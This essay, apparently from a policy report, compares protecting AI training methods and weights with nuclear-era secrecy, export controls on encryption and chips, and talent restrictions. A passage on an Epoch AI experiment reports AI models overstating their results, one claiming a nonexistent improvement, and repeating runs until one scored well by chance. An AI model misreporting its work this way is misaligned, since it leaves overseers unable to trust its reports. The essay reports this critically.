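Khan's network was still selling P-1 centrifuges in 1997, more than twenty years after he copied drawings in the Netherlands, and Iran later used P-1s to enrich uranium. Few AI training methods stay valuable for that long, because researchers publish them, competitors discover them independently, and better ones replace them.

The best-documented case is the reinforcement learning behind o1's long reasoning. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but didn't publish the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published a method with its R1 model, and Moonshot AI described a similar one the same week. Both companies found that rewarding a model for correct final answers was enough, without the more complicated techniques many researchers had expected to need.

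The American agencies' account makes it less certain that DeepSeek worked out the method on its own. When *Nature* reviewed their paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though they accepted that their training text probably contained AI-written pages from the web. But the method worked without copied answers. Within days of its publication, a team at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30.

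OpenAI had the idea to itself for longer than four months. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later became o1, so the company was ahead for at least 14 months. Much of the secrecy ended when OpenAI released o1, because competitors could see that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a similar advantage, since they already knew that an atomic bomb could work.

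So secrecy can protect an unreleased method for a year or more and a released one for perhaps a few months, though we can't tell from a single case how typical this is. Outsiders hear only about the secrets that got out, so the well-known examples probably make secrecy look weaker than it is.

Some AI methods last. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is still the basis of most leading models, but it gives nobody an advantage because everyone has it. An old centrifuge design, by contrast, was still worth millions of dollars to Libya, which had no better one.

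A leader doesn't need any one secret to last, however. A company that keeps finding new methods, and keeps each one to itself for a year, stays about a year ahead. A thief who got in only once would soon have out-of-date information, but one with permanent access, such as an employee who keeps passing on documents, would do far more damage. Staying ahead therefore takes constant effort, because an AI developer has to protect each new finding as its researchers make it, whereas the Dutch could have protected most of Urenco's valuable knowledge by keeping one man away from one set of drawings.

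### A rival that can use what it gets

Libya had drawings, machines and foreign teachers, but too few engineers to use them. China is in a very different position. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train a strong model on restricted chips, which the Chatham House commentary describes as normal behavior for companies facing such limits. Low absorptive capacity slowed many weapons programs regardless of export controls, but it won't do much to slow Chinese AI.

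A leak to a capable rival does more harm than a leak to a weak one, because the capable rival can apply a new method almost at once. But a capable rival also needs leaks less. If DeepSeek would have found a method in six months anyway, perfect secrecy would gain OpenAI only those six months. Secrecy about centrifuges might have gained decades against Libya, though Libya would probably have failed even with full information.

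China does share some of the Soviet Union's problems. Galeev and Sastry report that Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, which resembles the way Soviet agencies competed for the same IBM computer. They add that Beijing is trying to coordinate its provinces better, so this weakness may not last. China is also much less advanced in making chips than in designing models. Its absorptive capacity may therefore be high for algorithms but lower for chipmaking, the weakness that controls on chipmaking equipment exploit.

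The weapons-era lesson that written know-how is of little use without skilled people still applies to countries and groups with few AI researchers. A terrorist group that stole a description of a new training method could not use it. But it might be able to run a model from stolen weights, because the developers have already done the difficult part, as the makers of PCR machines did for their users. Weights are therefore more dangerous than algorithms in the hands of such groups, though a strong rival developer might learn more from the algorithms.

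### What a delay is worth

Delaying a rival's first bomb by five years leaves the rival with no bomb during that time. But if AI Frontiers is right that AI's value grows gradually, a rival under AI controls still gets nearly every ability the leader has, some months later.

A short delay can become more valuable when AI improves faster. If AI ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, a rival six months behind trails by 5 points. If progress doubles to 20 points a year, the same six-month delay leaves the rival 10 points behind. The lead's value also depends on how the leader uses it. A country whose models can find dangerous software flaws six months early could fix those flaws in its power stations and banks before anyone else's models find them, but it would gain very little from the delay if it did nothing with the time.

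The lead may also matter less than it seems. AI Frontiers points out that if slightly older models with public weights are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, controls on frontier models won't prevent most of the uses governments care about. This seems right for ordinary office work, where customers often choose a cheaper model. It is less convincing for cyberattacks or weapons research, where a slightly better model may give one side a large advantage.

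The contrast between bombs and AI isn't absolute. A crude bomb too heavy for any missile is much less threatening than a light one, which is why the MTCR's founders set a payload limit. Particular AI abilities can also have thresholds. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere, so delaying that ability would have the same kind of value as delaying a bomb. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could give its first builder a lasting advantage, but considers the idea unproven.

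It also helped nonproliferation a great deal that countries could do without the weapons. Sweden and Italy did not need a bomb, and Argentina did not need Condor II. A large country seems unlikely to give up AI in the same way, because its companies, hospitals and armed forces would all lose a useful tool. A government might still agree not to build one especially dangerous kind of system.

### Whether chips can produce know-how

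AI models can do some AI research, whereas IBM's computers could not invent better computers for the Soviet Union. A developer with enough chips might therefore be able to produce methods that it failed to steal. If so, denying hardware would also be a way to deny know-how.

Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to improve a trained model. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. People had published SDPO in January 2026, after the two models' training data ended.

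Neither AI model found anything comparable. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. It also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their reports overstated the results, so people had to check everything.

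In a further test, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still couldn't match the published result. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in their training data. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while the other, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. This closely resembles the trouble people had copying bombs and engines from documents. The comparison isn't exact, because the models may have failed through weaknesses that a competent human engineer wouldn't share.

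The test covered one method and a small budget. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used enough chip-hours for more than 900 such attempts. A large developer could let hundreds of them fail if it had an easy way to recognize a success, which could be difficult when the models exaggerate their results.

Newer evidence shows AI contributing much more when it works alongside people. In a November 2026 study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

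Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that if the trend in AI R&D continued, AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong this part of the case is.

Two weeks later METR published a test that helps explain why AI can speed up research so much yet still fail Epoch's test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave public models longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America reports that the models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes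 a similar result in two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both answers.

At present, chips seem to produce know-how mainly for developers that already have good researchers to choose problems and judge results. China has such researchers, so restricting its access to chips probably also slows its discovery of new methods. The AI models used in research are improving fast enough that this could change within a year. If they also learn to judge research, a country with more chips would pull further ahead in algorithms too.

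That would also make stolen weights more valuable. A thief who copied a model that was good at AI research would get something like a team of experienced assistants, and could run as many of them as it had chips for. The copied file would contain the model's research skill, whereas Khan could pass on only a small part of what Urenco's engineers knew, because most of their skill stayed with them in Almelo.

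### Expertise still moves with people

For now, a fairly small number of researchers have most of the judgment that AI lacks, and they can change employers. This reliance on experienced people is the part of the weapons record that applies best to AI. Britain's bomb designers needed what their colleagues had learned at Los Alamos, and Iraq made its fastest progress on centrifuges with German engineers on site. Epoch's result suggests that published papers also leave out some of what the researchers know.

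The Soviet Union rarely got help with computers from foreign specialists. Galeev and Sastry mention Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who defected to the Soviet Union and contributed to important advances there, but treat them as exceptions. China has recruited much more systematically. Its Thousand Talents Program offered specialists abroad well-paid positions, and Chinese recruiters have hired people from ASML and TSMC, the two companies whose skills China's chip industry needs most. Galeev and Sastry think that knowledge gained through recruitment is often more valuable than access to hardware, and that efforts to retain talent should accompany export controls.

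AI researchers can also take know-how with them when they change employers. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its work on AI models. An experienced researcher remembers which ideas failed, and can save a new employer months of experiments without stealing a document or disclosing anything a lawyer would recognize as a trade secret.

China depends less than Pakistan or Iraq did on people who studied or worked abroad. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work. Stopping researchers from moving to China might therefore slow its best developers only a little, because they can already learn from experienced colleagues at home.

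Chinese companies also have know-how to protect. The Information, an American technology publication, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and was holding their passports.

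## What each kind of denial costs the country that imposes it

DeepSeek's practice of holding employees' passports has an American precedent. In the 1950s, the United States kept a leading rocket scientist in Los Angeles for five years to stop him from taking his knowledge to China, then let him go there.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents) came to the United States from China as a student in 1935 and joined the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at Caltech. At the end of the Second World War, the Army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany, where he was among the first to question the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. In the summer of 1950, the FBI accused him of being a communist, based on friendships and social gatherings from the late 1930s, and he lost his security clearance.

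Dwayne Day's *A dragon in winter* traces the trouble to Qian's request to visit his elderly parents in China, which made an official uneasy. Two weeks after the accusation, Qian announced that he was leaving for China permanently. The government then kept him under what amounted to house arrest without charging him, reasoning that after five years he would no longer know any valuable secrets.

The government detained many others besides Qian. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy counted about 150 Chinese with useful technical skills who were detained after 1951, and the Wilson Center puts the number of scientists and students at roughly 175. According to a State Department telegram, by June 1954 the Defense Department had found only one person, Qian, whom it couldn't allow to leave, and he no longer wanted to go. The State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* records that the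 government revoked his restraining order on August 3, 1955. Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)* describes this as an exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War. Qian sailed for China that September and went on to lead its missile work.

Qian's secret information aged over the five years, but he lost little of his skill. He spent part of the time writing *Engineering Cybernetics*, a book on control systems that reviewers considered a major contribution. Day argues that officials failed to see that Qian was far more important than the information he had. In China he had to teach students the basics of aeronautical engineering before he could start a missile program, work that stolen documents could not have replaced.

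How much time Qian saved China is uncertain. UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024) quotes a 1960s book, *The China Cloud*, which claimed that without American help China would not have built its nuclear weapons and rockets until the late 1970s. China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, so the claim implied that American help had saved it about a decade. That estimate seems far too high. Nie Rongzhen was in charge of the bomb project, the Soviet Union gave China missile technology before 1960, and even Qian's biographer, Iris Chang, found his part in the missile program poorly documented.

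Dan Kimball, a Navy under-secretary who had tried for years to keep Qian in the country, called the government's treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did". If the government had left Qian alone, he might well have stayed and worked on American rockets, which would have denied China his skill without any loss to the United States. The wider detentions also seem to have been mostly unnecessary. Only 39 of the people detained had left the country by the time the committee reported, though more may have left later.

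### The Corson panel and open science

By the early 1980s American officials worried about Soviet visitors to universities and Soviet readers of scientific journals. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report was the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

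The panel found that the Soviet Union was getting a lot of damaging technology from the West, but nobody showed the panel a documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a critical loss. Legal equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. The panel acknowledged that this didn't prove universities were safe.

Secrecy also hindered research, because scientists who couldn't read each other's work would find errors later and repeat each other's mistakes. The best of them might avoid a restricted field altogether. The panel cited the transistor as an example of the benefits of openness. Information about it circulated freely in the early 1950s, which greatly helped the American electronics and computer industries, and these then supplied the armed forces.

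Publication also helps rivals, so the argument depends on which side can use new ideas faster. The panel believed that American industry absorbed technology better than the country's adversaries did, and would therefore keep its lead even if everyone read the same papers. The panel called this strategy "security by accomplishment".

The panel still wanted to protect some know-how. In fields such as microelectronics, university researchers were developing manufacturing "recipes", which were mostly tacit knowledge. The danger was therefore a visitor who joined a research team for months, rather than one who looked around the laboratory. The panel would restrict unclassified research only if it met all four of these tests:

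- The technology is developing rapidly and soon finds applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the panel wanted at most restrictions written into the research contract. These could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project and give the sponsoring agency 60 days to request changes to a paper, but no power to block publication.

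President Reagan adopted much of this in National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify federally funded research where security requires controlling it. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as clarifying a dispute that had run since the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that it left the administration a loophole. The directive does make an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, including the export control laws.

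Neither document fits AI well. The directive covers research that scientists ordinarily publish and excludes proprietary research, so it has little bearing on work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The panel's confidence about absorbing ideas is also less convincing when the rival is China, whose AI developers adopt new methods very quickly.

### Encryption

Encryption is an example of a government restricting something its own citizens need. In the 1970s academic researchers began publishing work on codes, which had been almost entirely a military subject. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on this research, but a committee set up to study the problem proposed only that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the agency. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, recount that the government then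 turned to export licenses for products, which it could enforce.

The licenses also weakened security inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of each product was expensive, so companies often sold the weaker version to everyone. Under a 1992 deal, products got quick approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken about 65,000 times as long.

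Some of this weakness lasted longer than the rules did. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old "export-grade" keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000 for several reasons. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* points out that foreign companies were already selling comparable products. Programmers around the world could add encryption to open-source software. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, but only if it was secure. A bill to loosen the rules had also passed five House committees by 1999, so the White House changed them before Congress could.

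The courts also threatened the export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that publishing his encryption code online was free speech, and he won in a district court and an appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the new rules then allowed the government to have the case dismissed, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Officials had already decided not to challenge code printed on paper. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how MIT Press printed an encryption program's source code in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government did nothing.

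Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had an interest in looser rules, but they accept that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. It became too expensive once ordinary businesses needed the technology, a point AI reached much sooner.

### Lost sales and unhappy allies

The cost of withholding machines is easier to measure than the cost of withholding know-how, because companies know which orders they lost. A National Academies panel estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

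Export controls can cost allies business too, and allies may refuse to go along with them. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on selling equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Western European governments told their firms to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. Buyers can also switch to suppliers outside the controls. After Congress tightened the rules on satellites in the late 1990s, a European manufacturer began offering China a satellite built without American parts that required an export license.

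The chip controls have had similar effects. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. But Nvidia, like the equipment maker in Flynn's example, had plenty of other customers, and its total revenue in the quarter of the charge was 69 percent higher than a year before.

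Friendly countries have less reason to accept the newest rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, and may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. A Malaysian data center company may therefore need a license that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't.

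### Retaliation and China's own chip industry

China can also withhold materials. On December 2, 2024, the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion.

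A larger dispute followed in the fall of 2025. The United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors. After the two presidents met at the end of October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. So the United States gave up a control for that year to keep its supply of rare earths. Tariffs were also part of the dispute, so the chip controls were not its only cause.

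The push that controls give to a rival's industry may be the largest cost, but China's effort is much older than the controls of October 2022. In 2015 Chinese planners were already aiming to meet 70 percent of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2025. They were far off course before the controls began. The research firm IC Insights found that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied only 16.7 percent of the Chinese market in 2021. The government's main chip investment fund has also grown in steps:

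| Phase of the fund | Year | Size in yuan | American controls by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion | Older limits on chipmaking equipment |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion | Restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion | Broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

The fund grew by 47 percent from the first phase to the second and by 69 percent from the second to the third. Some of the growth was probably a response to American pressure, but costs were also rising, and the fund is only one source of money.

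The clearer change was in demand for Chinese equipment. A former employee of Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told Reuters in December 2025 that Chinese chip factories had preferred American machines and given domestic suppliers little chance until export restrictions forced them to. Reuters also reported that the government now expected chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. These suppliers had had access to money for years, but the controls brought them customers whose factories they could learn from.

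That same month Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project had begun about six years earlier, after the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping such a machine to China but before the 2022 rules. So an older, narrower hardware control may have helped start the project, and the former ASML engineers helped it get this far.

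Supporters of the controls reply that China is still losing ground in AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology policy at the White House, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent as much in 2027. Huang and McGuire both have positions to defend, but their claims are compatible, because the controls can speed up Chinese toolmaking and still leave Chinese developers short of chips for years. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner China will have its own advanced equipment because of the controls.

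### Ways to guard AI know-how

Companies and governments have several ways to protect AI methods and weights. In the United States, their legal position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Measure | Legal position | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security at AI companies | Mostly voluntary, though a California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights | Slower work |
| Limits on publication | Companies may keep their methods secret, and the government can classify research it funds | Less checking by outsiders |
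| Rules on foreign staff | Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can need a license, but published research is exempt | Lost recruits |
| Trade-secret cases | Companies can sue, and the government can prosecute | Action only after the leak |
| Screening of customers | Companies can refuse service | Lost sales and less outside testing |
| Export rules on weights | No general listing since November 2026, but the government has used an order to one company | Harm to lawful users |

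Security is the most direct measure and can be very demanding. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND described five levels of protection and judged that the highest, meant to withstand the most capable governments, was not yet achievable. Approaching that level would require isolating the computers that hold the weights, which would make a model harder for researchers to experiment with and for customers to use.

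Trade-secret cases are slow. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and software, almost three years after he finished copying them. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson has argued that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake Boston's technology industry. A state that began enforcing these agreements to protect AI secrets could lose some of that advantage.

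*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export two finished models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. As with encryption, a rule aimed at foreigners took a product away from Americans. The order also raised the question of whether letting someone use a model on a company's own servers counts as an export.

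Published weights raise the issue that the Bernstein case left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections. People can publish weights and run them on computers, as they can with encryption code, but nobody can read weights for their ideas, so a court might not give them the same protection.

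### Whether the lead is worth it

Rules on foreign staff could do the most harm to the country that imposes them. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions, judged by papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2022, had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. A broad ban on foreigners would therefore remove far more talent than it could plausibly protect. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They stayed by choice, and a government that treated them all as suspects could drive some away, as happened with Qian.

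Secrecy also makes safety claims harder to check. Outside researchers can't repeat an experiment if the developer hides how it trained the model, and companies can't learn from mistakes that their competitors conceal. Some outside scrutiny is still possible, as when METR saw evidence from Anthropic that the public did not. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment, and an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may find it hard to publish bad news. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing safety results while withholding the methods that make models more capable, though the two often overlap.

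Advocates of secrecy think it is worth some loss of speed. Aschenbrenner argued that one company might hurt itself by accepting a 10 percent slowdown for better security, but that the country would gain if every company did so. He considered progress at 90 percent of the old pace much better than letting rivals steal everything. The Corson panel's reasoning suggests otherwise, because the panel expected restrictions to discourage good researchers and slow the whole field for years.

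Their disagreement is partly about numbers. If secrecy slows the leader's research by 10 percent, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If secrecy also keeps each new method from a rival for an extra six months, and the rival's own pace doesn't change, the slowdown cancels that gain in five years. A 30 percent slowdown cancels it in less than two. A rival that depends on copying would slow down along with the leader, so the leader would lose less of its gain. Nobody has measured the slowdown, so Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is only an illustration.

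By the Corson panel's four tests, the case for restricting AI research is mixed. Unpublished training methods advance quickly, are close to the "recipes" the panel wanted to protect, and could plausibly give a military advantage to a rival that stole them. But the United States is no longer the only source of strong methods, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their own. The tests therefore favor guarding the few methods that rivals don't have and leaving the rest of AI research open. Companies can do this by limiting each secret to the employees who need it, whatever their nationality. They would lose fewer recruits this way than with a ban on foreigners, and would also guard against leaks by Americans.
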